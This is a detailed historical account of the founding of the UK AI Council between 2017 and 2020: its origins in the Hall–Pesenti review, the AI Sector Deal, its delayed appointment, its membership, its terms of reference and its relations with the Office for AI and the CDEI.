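# The founding of the UK AI Council, 2017–2020

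## The Hall–Pesenti review and the council it proposed

The UK AI Council was a committee of outside experts that advised the British government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2023. Its members came from companies, universities and the public sector. The government's *AI Council* page calls it a "non-statutory expert committee", meaning that ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament and it had no legal powers. It last met on 21 June 2023, when its members' terms were coming to an end, according to a government notice also headed *AI Council*.

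The idea for the UK AI Council came from *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, an independent report of October 2017 by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. In the report, usually called the Hall–Pesenti review, they proposed a council to oversee the delivery of a whole programme, but the Council that eventually met had an advisory role.

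### The Industrial Strategy and its sector deals

Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016 wanting a more active industrial policy than her predecessor's. She soon created the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) out of two older departments (Mahmood, Hutton and Pickett, 2025, *Industrial strategy in the UK*, House of Commons Library briefing). Her government issued a consultation paper in January 2017 that identified AI as a major opportunity, and on 27 November 2017 it published the full Industrial Strategy, a plan to raise productivity. The strategy set four long-term "Grand Challenges", including one on AI and data. Boris Johnson's government scrapped the strategy in March 2021, but the AI Council, which the strategy had produced, continued for another two years.

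Part of the strategy consisted of sector deals, each an agreement between the government and one industry. Mahmood and colleagues list three main elements of a deal: a competitive fund for research and development, policies to support skills, and an industry council of government, companies and experts. The coalition government of 2010 to 2015 had already relied on similar high-level forums, in which industry leaders and senior members of the government discussed what was holding a sector back.

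Some industries already had a council when they negotiated their sector deals. *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017), in which the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy presented the first four deals, describes the construction industry making its agreement through the Construction Leadership Council and the car industry having the support of the Automotive Council. It names no such body for AI, and instead cites the Hall–Pesenti review and the business leaders, academics and research councils who had taken part in it.

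The review began in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was responsible for digital policy. The government announced it on 26 February 2017 in a press release titled *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, a few days before the Culture Secretary, Karen Bradley, was due to publish a Digital Strategy. The Business Secretary, Greg Clark, backed the review in the same release. Their two departments therefore shared responsibility for AI from the start, and both later sponsored the Council.

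Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton and a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the first from outside North America. Pesenti ran BenevolentTech, the technology arm of the British company BenevolentAI, and had earlier led the development of IBM's Watson platform. Ministers asked them what AI needed to "thrive and grow" in the UK, and how government and industry could work together to support it. They did not ask how the state should regulate the technology. The February release said the answer "could inform a sector deal", and quoted an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add some £654 billion to the British economy by 2035.

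### The eighteen recommendations

The government's list, *Recommendations of the review* (2017), groups Hall and Pesenti's 18 recommendations under four headings. On data, they wanted government and industry to develop data trusts, frameworks under which organisations share data with agreed rights and duties. They also wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their underlying data in machine-readable form, and a default rule that anyone with the right to read published research may also mine it by computer. The six recommendations on skills included an industry-sponsored Masters programme with a first cohort of 300 students, at least 200 more PhD places, and an international fellowship scheme. On research, they proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, until then limited to five universities, become the national institute for AI and data science, that universities use clearer terms for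 licensing inventions and forming companies, and that research bodies negotiate together for computing capacity. To increase the use of AI by businesses and public services, they proposed the AI Council, a framework for explaining decisions made by AI, more government support for AI businesses through the trade department, practical guidance for companies, a programme to prepare the public sector, and public challenge funds open to AI projects.

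Pesenti called the proposals "deliberately specific" in the government's press release of 15 October, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). The authors addressed eight of the eighteen to universities, companies, research bodies, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), or the trade association techUK, rather than to ministers. No single department could carry out all eighteen, and someone would have to keep track of them.

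### Recommendation 13

Hall and Pesenti gave the job of keeping track to a UK AI Council, which they proposed in Recommendation 13. The one-line version of the recommendation was that government should work with industry and experts to set up the council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK". They gave their reasons in the main text of the review.

Hall and Pesenti started from the fact that AI firms were spread across the whole economy. The government's examples in *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* included a health-advice app, a chatbot for HSBC's customers, a teaching platform, a law firm with its own team of computer scientists, and Oxbotica, which made software for driverless cars. These businesses shared a set of techniques but had different customers and regulators, and no obvious reason to meet. Hall and Pesenti concluded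 that the sector therefore had no clear leadership. A minister who wanted a deal with "the AI industry" in 2017 would have had trouble identifying who could speak for it.

Hall and Pesenti also thought that firms and universities collaborated too little. This mattered for their skills proposals, because a Masters programme that companies pay for and universities teach needs the two to agree on what students should learn.

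Hall and Pesenti's remaining reason was public trust, which they thought a visible group of experts could help to build. This is the weakest part of their case, because visibility helps only if people believe the experts are disinterested. The group's job would be to promote AI, and its members would include people who made their living from it. Hall and Pesenti recognised this problem when they discussed governance.

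Hall and Pesenti described the Council as a "strategic oversight group". They wanted its members to be an expert leadership group, not a trade association promoting the interests of its member companies. They also wanted a champion for AI at Cabinet level, who might co-chair the Council. Their model was the government's existing partnership with the cybersecurity industry.

The Cyber Growth Partnership gives an idea of what that meant in practice. Matt Hancock, then the digital minister at DCMS, co-chaired it with Gavin Patterson, the chief executive of BT. According to the government's announcement, *Digital Economy Minister co-chairs first Cyber Growth Partnership meeting*, its purpose was to give "oversight and strategic guidance" on the sector's development, a phrase very close to Hall and Pesenti's own. Security firms, academics, investors and users debated several initiatives with Hancock,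 including the government's commitment to double its cybersecurity spending to £1.9 billion over five years.

Hancock did not sit in the Cabinet at the time, so a Cabinet-level co-chair would have put the AI Council a rank above its model. There was a precedent in the car industry, where Vince Cable co-chaired the Automotive Council while he was Business Secretary in the coalition. In *Business Secretary co-chairs his first Automotive Council meeting*, he praised it as a good model of partnership between a sector and the government. Departments and universities have more reason to answer questions from a council without legal powers when a Cabinet minister chairs it than when a private citizen does. But Hall and Pesenti wrote only that the champion *might* co-chair, so ministers were free to set up the council without a Cabinet-level co-chair.

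They then set the Council five deliverables:

1. It would deliver the review. The other seventeen recommendations needed an owner, and this task made the Council responsible for seeing them through, including those that depended on universities and companies. Here the oversight role is at its plainest.
2. It would coordinate the skills programmes. The Masters courses, the conversion degrees for graduates of other subjects, the PhD places and the fellowships had different funders and different hosts. Without a coordinator, companies might have sponsored courses that did not match what universities were planning.
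3. It would advise policymakers. Any expert committee can do this, and it is the task that most resembles what the Council actually did from 2019.
4. It would oversee data trusts. A hospital that holds scans and a company that wants to train a system on them need terms that both can accept, and the first recommendation called for "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" to make such exchanges secure and mutually beneficial. Hall and Pesenti wanted the Council to watch over that programme.
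5. It would supply expertise on fairness and accountability. The authors had given the main practical task in this area, the framework for explaining AI decisions, to the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The Council's part was to contribute knowledge to work that others would lead.

A committee of eminent people who meet a few times a year would normally offer advice and expertise. Delivering a programme, coordinating courses and overseeing data-sharing schemes are management tasks, which require staff, time and some authority over the people doing the work. Ministers could easily accept a council of experts and leave the management to civil servants.

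### Why the Council was not to govern AI

Hall and Pesenti said the Council should not itself govern AI or the use of data, because it would have a conflict of interest. For example, if a company asked to use patients' records to train a diagnostic system, a council created to promote the use of AI would have a reason to approve the request before examining it, and some of its members might work for companies that wanted similar permissions. Even a fair decision would look suspect, which would undermine the public trust the Council was meant to build.

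In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for the sciences and for the humanities and social sciences, had already proposed another body for that job in a joint report, *Data Management and Use: Governance in the 21st Century*. The academies found that existing bodies did much of what was needed but worked in silos and left gaps between them. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) sets out their proposal for a new independent body to "steward the governance landscape as a whole". Its staff would keep watch on how organisations handle data, judge how well they were doing it and look ahead to new problems. The body would also build good practice, set standards, and propose solutions where interests clashed. It would work alongside regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which would keep their roles.

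The two proposed bodies differed most in their purpose and in who would sit on them. The academies wanted theirs to be led by experts from many disciplines, including people who could represent the public interest. Their main principle was that systems for governing data should promote "human flourishing". Under it they set four others: protect individual and collective rights, make trade-offs openly and inclusively, learn from success and failure, and strengthen existing democratic governance. Growth of the AI industry was not among these principles, although the academies did argue that clear rules would give companies the confidence to try new things. Their working group also included an industry representative, Antony Walker of techUK, who said that a stewardship body could help to "anticipate and head off" risks from AI.

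In the Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017), three days after the Hall–Pesenti review came out, Ottoline Leyser welcomed the attention the review had given to the academies' report, which she had co-chaired. The Society had contributed its views to the review, and several of the recommendations matched ones it had already made. Leyser still spoke of a data governance framework as yet to be developed. The government later created a separate body to advise on ethics, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it announced alongside the Council.

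The division of labour was sensible but unclear in one place, because overseeing data trusts comes close to governing the use of data. Whoever oversees the terms on which hospitals and companies share records will eventually have to say that some terms are unacceptable, which brings back the conflict of interest.

### Hall's account in 2026

In the October press release, the government promised only that ministers would consider the recommendations in talks on a possible sector deal. Six weeks later the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy announced a deal, which it said built on the review.

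On 14 April 2026, Hall told MPs that the review "effectively led to" both the national AI strategy and the AI Council, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She was speaking more than eight years after co-writing the review, and she had also sat on the Council, as had Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor giving evidence beside her. The 2017 documents support her claim about the Council, since the review proposed one by name and the government based its deal on the review. The link to the national strategy is less direct, because the strategy came later and the Council contributed to it.

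The published review grouped its themes as data, skills, research and uptake. Hall, who said she had just reminded herself of what was in the report, listed them to the Business and Trade Committee as data, skills, adoption and leadership. The lack of leadership was one of the original reasons for having a council. Hall described the plan for adoption as "helping people to help themselves" and said that central imposition would not work.

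An MP asked Hall which single government action would do most for the UK's position in frontier AI. In part of her answer, she said she did not know where ministers now got their advice on AI. "There is no AI Council any more," she said, and so, as far as she could see, the government was getting no independent advice. She did not mention overseeing delivery, the first of the five tasks that she and Pesenti had set for the Council in 2017.

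## The AI Sector Deal and the appointment of the Council, 2018–2019

On 26 April 2018 the government and the AI industry launched the AI Sector Deal, an agreement that turned the Hall–Pesenti review into a list of commitments and promised an AI Council to oversee them. Business Secretary Greg Clark and Digital Secretary Matt Hancock signed the foreword with Hall and Pesenti, who was by then Facebook's vice president for AI. More than 50 companies and organisations had contributed to the deal, according to the government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment*. Speaking at Imperial College London, Hancock referred to the deal's "vital place at the heart of the Industrial Strategy" in a speech published as *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*.

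### The money

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* was a package of up to £0.95 billion. Up to £603 million of this counted as newly allocated, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The total excluded a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles.

The £603 million included contributions from industry and universities as well as government money. In its launch announcement, the UK government (2018) counted more than £300 million of newly allocated government funding for AI research and almost £300 million of private investment, which suggests that about half of the new money was public. Government and industry both funded some of the programmes. For example, the government put £93 million into robots for dangerous places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and industry committed £69 million.

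Old and new money are hard to tell apart in the list of commitments. The list includes £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, reports that the government had promised the same sum in March 2014 to found the institute.

Two months after the launch, the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) gave two different versions of the split between new and old money. One paragraph lists £603 million of new money and £342 million of old, as in the deal. Another lists £525 million and £421 million. Both pairs add up to about £0.95 billion, but the second counts about £78 million less as new money, and the government did not explain why.

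### Who was to oversee whom

In the deal, the government promised that the Council would bring together senior people from companies and universities, "with ministerial representation". It would "drive action, oversee implementation of the deal, galvanise industry, and advise government". Three of these four tasks go beyond advice, so at this stage ministers had accepted most of the role that Hall and Pesenti proposed in Recommendation 13.

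The Office for AI, a new government unit, was responsible for the work itself. Hancock told the Lords committee that it would be a "joint unit between BEIS and DCMS", with civil servants reporting directly to ministers. It originated in the Industrial Strategy of November 2017, according to PublicTechnology's *Government names DeepMind chief as top AI adviser*, and the two departments set it up in early 2018, according to UKAuthority's *Appointments endorse need for cross-sector AI collaboration*.

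The Office would first agree a plan for each part of the deal, with measures of success. It would then carry out the plans and report regularly to the Council, which would oversee delivery. Ministers would hold "challenge sessions" with the Office on its progress. The civil servants running the wider Industrial Strategy would also question the Office about its timetable and ambition, and pass problems up to ministers.

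The Office therefore answered to both ministers and the Council, but only ministers could give it orders. The Office was also meant to support the Council, so the Council would depend for information on the people whose work it was checking. In the same part of the deal, the government wrote that the Office would lead the oversight of implementation. Only ministerial representation could have given the Council some influence, because a minister at its meetings could turn a complaint into an instruction. The government did not say which minister would attend, or whether that minister would chair.

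Ministers made a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), responsible for ethics. Hancock told the Lords committee that the CDEI would not be a regulator, but he cited a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, as an example of the approach. The government also intended to give the CDEI a basis in law. The committee noticed both points and warned ministers against creating a regulator by accident.

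Hancock's list of the CDEI's jobs included developing data trusts, which Hall and Pesenti had wanted the Council to oversee. In its June reply to the committee, the government described designing the trusts with the Office for AI as a "core function" of the CDEI. Elsewhere in the reply, it named the Council as a third partner in the work but gave it no oversight role. This arrangement eased the conflict of interest in Hall and Pesenti's plan.

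### A chair but no members

Under the deal's timetable, the government would announce the Council's members, then create the Council and hold its first meeting in the second quarter of 2018. It announced a chair on 26 June, four days before the quarter ended (Jersey Evening Post, *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI*, 2018).

The chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, an online platform that gave companies information about AI and access to experts. She also ran CogX, a large gathering of AI specialists, and had earlier co-founded the video distribution company Rightster. Her background in bringing businesses and AI experts together suited her better to galvanising industry and promoting AI than to checking a government programme.

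In the same announcement, the UK government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, Hancock made Hall the Skills Champion for AI and Goldstaub the Business Champion. Hassabis, chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, became an adviser to the Office for AI, not a member of the Council. Hall and Pesenti had asked for a Cabinet-level champion, but the government gave the title to two people from outside government, who would work "alongside Ministers", engage industry and raise the profile of the AI and Data Grand Challenge.

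The announcement also gave a new list of the Council's tasks: advising the government on its own use of AI, promoting cooperation between industries, improving businesses' understanding of the technology and identifying barriers to growth. The list did not include overseeing the deal. Instead, the government said that the Office for AI was responsible for "overseeing implementation of the UK's AI strategy". Press releases are often imprecise, and this one alone would not prove a change of plan, but the government divided the work in much the same way a year later.

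### What the Lords committee wanted

The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, after a nine-month inquiry and ten days before the deal. The government replied on 28 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Of the committee's 74 recommendations, four gave the Council a leading role, and two of these concerned the public more than the industry.

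The committee wanted industry to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI makes "significant or sensitive" decisions about them. It wanted the Council to work out how to do this. It warned against repeating AdChoices, the online advertising industry's labelling scheme, which it considered largely ineffective.

The government replied that it would raise the matter with the Council. Until then, each business could decide whether and how to tell its customers. The government also pointed to the Data Protection Act 2018, which obliges an organisation to inform the person affected when the law requires a fully automated decision. That person can then ask the organisation to reconsider or to have a human retake the decision. This right is useful but narrow, because it does not apply when, for example, a loan officer makes the final decision after reading a computer's score. The committee's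 scheme could have covered such decisions.

The committee also asked for standards on intelligible AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed some uses. The CDEI would write guidance, and AI developers would agree standards for their own fields under the Council's auspices.

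The government resisted this, arguing that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, could make transparency prohibitively difficult. The health department added that many of the most important medical uses would rely on deep learning, and that the recommendation could interfere with existing work. It preferred partial methods, such as explaining how much weight an algorithm gave to each input. The health department's concern was reasonable, since a blanket rule could have kept useful diagnostic tools from patients. But the committee had also asked who should bring developers together to agree standards, and the government did not mention the Council in its answer on intelligible AI.

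The committee's remaining two requests were that the Council identify what was helping or hindering businesses in using AI, and that it oversee a national policy framework that the Office for AI would write. The government answered the first with several paragraphs about broadband, although it had listed identifying barriers among the Council's tasks two days earlier. It did not respond directly to the second, but said that the reporting arrangements for the Grand Challenge might need to change once the Council existed, and that the Office's reporting duties would depend on what it decided. The government did not repeat the promise that the Office would report to the Council, though this was not necessarily a retreat, because the committee had been asking about annual reports to Parliament.

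### The delay

In the same reply, the government said it was still considering the Council's terms and members and expected to set it up "over the coming months".

Five months later the Lords debated the report, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, welcomed Goldstaub's appointment and asked when the Council would be "up and running". Lord Henley, the business minister answering for the government, gave no date and said only that it had announced the chairmanship of the Council, "which will go on to be set up".

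The CDEI was moving faster. By the time of the debate, it had a chair, Roger Taylor, and was starting studies of bias and of microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to individuals using their data. The government had finished consulting on the centre's role. Two days later, peers discussed the outcome, and Clement-Jones welcomed the clearer remit, according to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

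The government named the Council's members on 16 May 2019, almost eleven months after naming the chair. In its progress report that month, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), subtitled "one year on", the UK government promised to hold the first meeting by summer 2019. The Council met on 9 September, more than fourteen months after the end of the quarter set in the original timetable. No official reason for the delay is on record, whether in the government's reply to the Lords, Henley's speech, the announcement of the members or the progress report. Jeremy Wright had replaced Hancock as Digital Secretary in the meantime, which may have slowed things down.

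The deal went ahead without the Council. In February 2019 the government announced 16 new centres for doctoral training, which would produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, along with research fellowships and the first industry funding for Masters places. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, ran three pilots of data trusts, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, and published its findings in April 2019. Hall and Pesenti had wanted the Council to coordinate the skills programmes and oversee the data trusts, but both were well under way before it had any members besides the chair. Nobody outside government had been doing the checking that ministers had promised, even if the civil service arguably never needed a council to deliver the programme. By May 2019 the Office for AI had been running the deal for a year without reporting to a council, and taking on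 an overseer would have meant changing how it worked.

### The members

The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence* lists 21 members besides Goldstaub. The table groups them by the posts they held at the time.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | Alice Bentinck (Entrepreneur First), Chris Bishop (Microsoft Research), Ann Cairns (Mastercard), Paul Clarke (Ocado), Priya Lakhani (CENTURY Tech), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Marc Warner (Faculty) |
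| Universities and research institutes | Pete Burnap (Cardiff), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Nick Jennings (Imperial College), David Lane (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics), Neil Lawrence (Sheffield, and also Amazon), Máire O'Neill (Queen's University Belfast), Adrian Smith (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Public bodies | Rachel Dunscombe (NHS Digital Academy), Patricia Hodgson (CDEI), Mark Walport (UK Research and Innovation), Alice Webb (BBC) |
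| Civil society and learned societies | Claire Craig (Royal Society), Kriti Sharma (AI for Good), Martin Tisné (Luminate) |

The companies had seven or eight seats, depending on how one counts Lawrence, who was both a professor and Amazon's director of machine learning. Including Goldstaub, half of the 22 were women, which mattered because the government had given the Council the lead on making the AI workforce more diverse. The Council included members from universities in all four nations of the UK.

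Pesenti had told the Lords committee that the Council should not be too big, and should mix industry, academia and government, with one or two representatives each from large companies and start-ups. Hancock had wanted it to include small businesses, and firms that use AI as well as firms that develop it. The list met Hancock's wishes better than Pesenti's. Lakhani's company made educational software, while Cairns came from a payments company and Clarke from an online grocer, both of which used AI in their business. But 22 members was a lot for a committee meant to drive action. The list included no ministers and no one from a trade union or consumer group.

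Goldstaub chose the members with Wright, Clark and the Office for AI, after what the government called "wide engagement across industry, academia and the public sector". The Office therefore helped to pick the people who were to oversee it under the deal. The government had publicly advertised for a chair of the interim CDEI in January 2018, but it mentioned no advertisement or open competition for seats on the Council. This way of choosing members suits a group of advisers, whom ministers need to find useful, better than it suits an overseer, especially as some members ran organisations involved in the programme. Walport's agency funded AI research, and Smith's institute led the fellowships.

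### From industry body to expert committee

The government promised an "industry-led" council in the Industrial Strategy, and called it a "new industry body" when it named Goldstaub in June 2018. By May 2019 the Council had become an "independent expert committee", meant to help boost the growth of AI and promote its adoption and ethical use. The new label fitted the membership, since at least half the members came from outside business. It was also closer to Hall and Pesenti's idea of an expert group that did not lobby for its member companies.

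When the label changed, the Council's role also shrank. In the progress report, the government said that it had formed the Council to "strengthen the conversation between academia, industry, and the Public Sector". The Office for AI was now responsible for overseeing the Grand Challenge and delivering the deal. ITV News' *Government reveals experts joining new AI Council* (2019) described a committee that would "discuss" how to promote the technology. Ministers never announced that they had dropped the Council's oversight of the deal, but they stopped mentioning it while the Council had no members who could object.

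In May 2021, two months after scrapping the Industrial Strategy, the government published one more account of the programme, *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*. A later government withdrew the one-year progress report, and the withdrawal notice directs readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025, a ten-year plan that replaced the policy under which ministers had created the Council.

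## The Council's remit, rules and place in government

Ministers at BEIS and DCMS approved the *AI Council Terms of Reference*, which set out the Council's reduced role. The Council would advise the government and give "high-level leadership" to the AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, universities and public bodies working on AI. The terms do not mention the AI Sector Deal.

### A committee without powers

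The Council was a non-statutory expert committee, so ministers could rewrite its terms or close it without a vote in Parliament. It could not demand papers from departments or give orders, and its terms gave it no budget. When it stopped meeting in June 2023, the government invited its members to become individual advisers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the *AI Council* page.

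The Council's members were independent in the sense that they sat as individuals and could disagree with ministers in public. The Council itself was much less independent. It had no staff of its own, and people could follow it on Twitter only through the Office for AI's account.

### The five tasks

Ministers gave the Council five tasks:

- provide an open dialogue between industry, academia and government, "ensuring fresh action where it is needed"
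- advise across government on the responsible adoption of AI "for the betterment of society"
- share expertise in research and development
- look ahead for new AI technologies, their applications and their impact
- work on public perception, and raise the profile of the AI and Data Grand Challenge

A committee can do nearly all of this by meeting, talking and writing. The phrase "fresh action" comes closest to the ambitions of 2017, but ministers did not say who would take it.

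The Council's work on public perception could conflict with its advisory role. The government's *AI Council* page described one of the Council's main areas of focus as developing public understanding and "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, in order to boost confidence. Some negative perceptions are correct, however, and a member who thought the public was right to distrust automated decisions about benefits, for example, would have been expected both to tell ministers so and to reassure the public.

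The remit was about growth, adoption and responsible use. Ministers did not name severe risks from advanced AI, such as people using it to build weapons or losing control of it. Members could raise such risks as part of their task of looking ahead for new technologies and their impact, but nobody had the job of doing so. The government later created a separate organisation for this work, now called the AI Security Institute. Hall told the Business and Trade Committee that it had come out of Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park.

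### Members and their time

The two Secretaries of State invited the chair to serve, and the three of them then invited the members. Members were unpaid and served terms of up to three years, normally for no more than two terms. The chair and the Office for AI would review the membership regularly, so the Office had a say in who stayed as well as who joined.

Members sat in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. In practice this was mostly true. The last list of members on the *AI Council* page describes Mark Walport as formerly of UK Research and Innovation and Patricia Hodgson as formerly of the CDEI, so both had kept their seats after leaving the posts they held in 2019. DeepMind is a partial exception, because Mustafa Suleyman is no longer on the list but Lila Ibrahim, also of DeepMind, is. Ministers may have invited individuals while also considering which companies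 they came from.

The Council was to meet for half a day every quarter, and outside London twice a year. Members had to attend most meetings, and at least two a year, and could not send deputies. The UK government expected this to take each member about two days a quarter. For the 22 people named in 2019, that is a combined total of about 176 days a year, which is less than one full-time civil servant works and probably too little to coordinate a national skills programme.

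### From a recommendation to an answer

Members who thought hospitals needed better rules for buying AI systems, for example, would first have had to get the subject onto the Council's list of priorities for the year, which the Council set with advice from the Office for AI. A working group could then take it up, again depending on the Office's advice. A Council member would lead the group, outsiders could join it, and health department officials would probably take part.

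While it worked, the group had to keep talking to the Office, including about its "likely findings, recommendations or advice". Ministers wanted the government to be well placed to respond. The rule is sensible because an official who knows what is coming can look for money, or point out a legal obstacle before the group wastes months on a proposal. But the official could also talk the group out of an awkward recommendation before anyone outside had seen it.

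If the full Council adopted the recommendation, the health department would have to respond at the next meeting, about three months later. This is the strongest rule in the terms, but the department could reject the recommendation, and the terms set out no further step. The rule was also weakened because only BEIS and DCMS had approved the terms, committing the health department on its behalf.

Ministers from BEIS and DCMS would attend at least one Council meeting a year, and others if the chair invited them for a relevant item. The chair would also meet the two Secretaries of State once a year to discuss "the Council's work programme and progress". This differed from the Sector Deal, under which the Office for AI was to report to the Council on the government's progress.

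The Council relied on the Office for AI at almost every step. Civil servants from the Office formed the secretariat, which arranged and minuted meetings, coordinated papers and gave the Council guidance. Others from the Office attended meetings to inform the discussion. Yet the government, in describing the Council's aims, listed the Office first among those the Council was to advise.

The secretariat also controlled what became public. The terms included a presumption of openness, and the Council was to publish its papers "where possible and practical", along with summaries of its meetings that left out who had said what. Members could not disclose the contents of papers until the secretariat had released them. They could speak to the media in a personal capacity if they made clear that their views were not necessarily the Council's.

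This is an ordinary arrangement for a government committee, and part-time volunteers need somebody to do the paperwork. It works well enough when the officials want the committee's advice.

### Three designs compared

The table sets the terms beside the two earlier plans for the Council.

| | Hall–Pesenti review, 2017 | AI Sector Deal, 2018 | Terms of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' role | A Cabinet-level champion who might co-chair | "Ministerial representation" on the Council | Guests, at least once a year or when the chair invites them |
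| Oversight of delivery | Council delivers the review | Council oversees the deal, and the Office for AI reports to it | Not mentioned |
| Skills programmes | Council coordinates them | Council leads efforts on diversity in the workforce | Not mentioned |
| Data trusts | Council oversees them | Government explores them with industry | Not mentioned |
| Advice | Council advises policymakers and supplies expertise on fairness | Council advises government | Council advises across government, and departments must reply |

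The terms left the Council in a weaker position than the Sector Deal had in every row except the last. That row was an improvement because the terms included a promise, absent from the Sector Deal, that departments would answer the Council's advice.

Skills and data sharing remained part of the Council's work. The *AI Council* page lists both among its areas of focus and describes its job on data as "exploring" how to develop and deploy safe and fair frameworks for sharing it. The Council could therefore study data trusts and recommend how they should work, but it had no authority over anyone who ran one.

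Some officials continued to describe the older role. *A guide to using AI in the public sector*, published in 2019 by the Government Digital Service and the Office for AI, describes the Council as "providing high-level leadership on implementing the AI Sector Deal". The inconsistency is perhaps small, since leadership is vaguer than oversight and, in the same list, the Office for AI is the body that will "coordinate and oversee" the national AI strategy. The guide may simply have followed the text of the deal.

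### Was a light committee the right choice?

There was a good case for setting up the Council without legislation. Ministers did not have to wait for Parliament, and the experience of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) suggests that a more formal body would have had its own delays. The government had intended to put the CDEI into law, and in February 2021 it was still considering what the centre's functions should be. However, the Council still took well over a year to assemble, so avoiding legislation did not save much time at the start.

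The small time commitment also made it easier to recruit senior people. An executive at Mastercard or the director of a research institute can find eight days a year but is unlikely to take on a second management job. Because members could not send deputies, the government got the people it had invited. In the UK government's announcement of the members, the trade association techUK said the Council would give ministers access to "the insights, input and expertise we need". A committee that runs no programmes also has none to defend, so its members should find it easier to say that one is failing.

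Lorna Gratton, then co-head of the Office for AI, told peers in October 2020 that the Council gave her office "lots of input and ideas" on bringing universities and industry together, and said "we listen to its advice regularly", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). She did not give an example of a decision that the Council had changed. The Council had no powers, so it depended on officials' willingness to listen, and outsiders could not easily tell whether its advice had any effect.

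The other objection is the conflict of interest that Hall and Pesenti recognised in 2017. Giving the Council an advisory role reduced that conflict but did not remove it.

### The Faculty contract

In December 2018 DCMS awarded Faculty, a London AI company, a £219,000 contract to identify best practice in the government's use of AI, according to Tussell's contract database entry *Cross government AI adoption review* (2019). The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) confirms that the government finished the review in 2019. In its progress report of May 2019, the UK government counted the work with Faculty among the achievements of the Sector Deal and said it was considering how to use the findings to improve productivity and public services. That month, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, joined the Council.

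None of this amounts to wrongdoing. DCMS awarded the contract almost five months before the government named Warner as a member and more than eight months before the Council first met, and the Council had no say over contracts. When the press questioned Faculty's closeness to Downing Street during the pandemic, Warner replied in a profile on the company's website, *We've made 10 years of progress in a few months*, that Faculty had worked with the government "long before Boris Johnson was PM" and that he had joined the Council under Theresa May.

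The difficulty was with the Council's future advice, because part of its job was to encourage the adoption of AI, and a company that helps government departments adopt AI gains when they adopt more of it. Other members whose companies sold AI also stood to gain from wider adoption.

Under the UK government's terms, members could not use information from the Council for personal gain, or use the Council to promote their own private interests or those of connected people and companies. They had to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the standard code for British public office, which required them to "declare and resolve any interests and relationships". Published meeting summaries were anonymous but could name members to record a conflict of interest.

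These rules were reasonable but left a lot to the members' own judgement. The terms did not provide for a public register of interests, and they did not set out when a member should leave the room or who would decide.

The Council's loss of oversight reduced this problem. The *Recommendations of the review* had asked for a programme to prepare the public sector for AI and "spread best practice", and Faculty's contract covered part of that work. If the Council had overseen delivery, Warner would have been helping to judge a programme that included his own company's work. As an adviser, he could at most argue for more work of that kind.

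Neil Lawrence, another former member, raised a related worry with the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026. He said that the advice in DSIT "is dominated by people with supply-side interests", meaning those who can provide infrastructure, and that much of it came through lobbying for the government to invest or to form partnerships it could announce. He wanted ministers to pay more attention to the small and medium-sized businesses that might use AI, and to back the competition regulator in making room for them.

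Lawrence was talking about DSIT in 2026, almost three years after the Council's last meeting, and he did not criticise the Council. His complaint could even support having such a body, since the Council included people from organisations that used AI as well as from companies that sold it. He also has a commercial interest as chief scientist of Trent AI.

### The Council, the Office for AI and the CDEI

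The Council was one of three new bodies, alongside the Office for AI and the CDEI. In June 2018 the government said that together they would make sure it addressed the AI and Data Grand Challenge (WiredGov, *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, 2018). Roughly, the Council advised, the Office for AI carried out policy, and the CDEI studied how to keep AI safe and ethical. For software that sorts job applications, for example, the Council might advise on what was stopping employers from using it well, the Office might run a scheme to help them, and the CDEI would study whether the software was biased.

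The boundary between the Council and the CDEI was not entirely clear. The Council was to advise on "responsible" adoption, which is hard to do without covering some of the CDEI's subject, and both bodies had an interest in how organisations share data. Hodgson was at first a member of both, but after she left the CDEI, the Council's list included no serving CDEI member.

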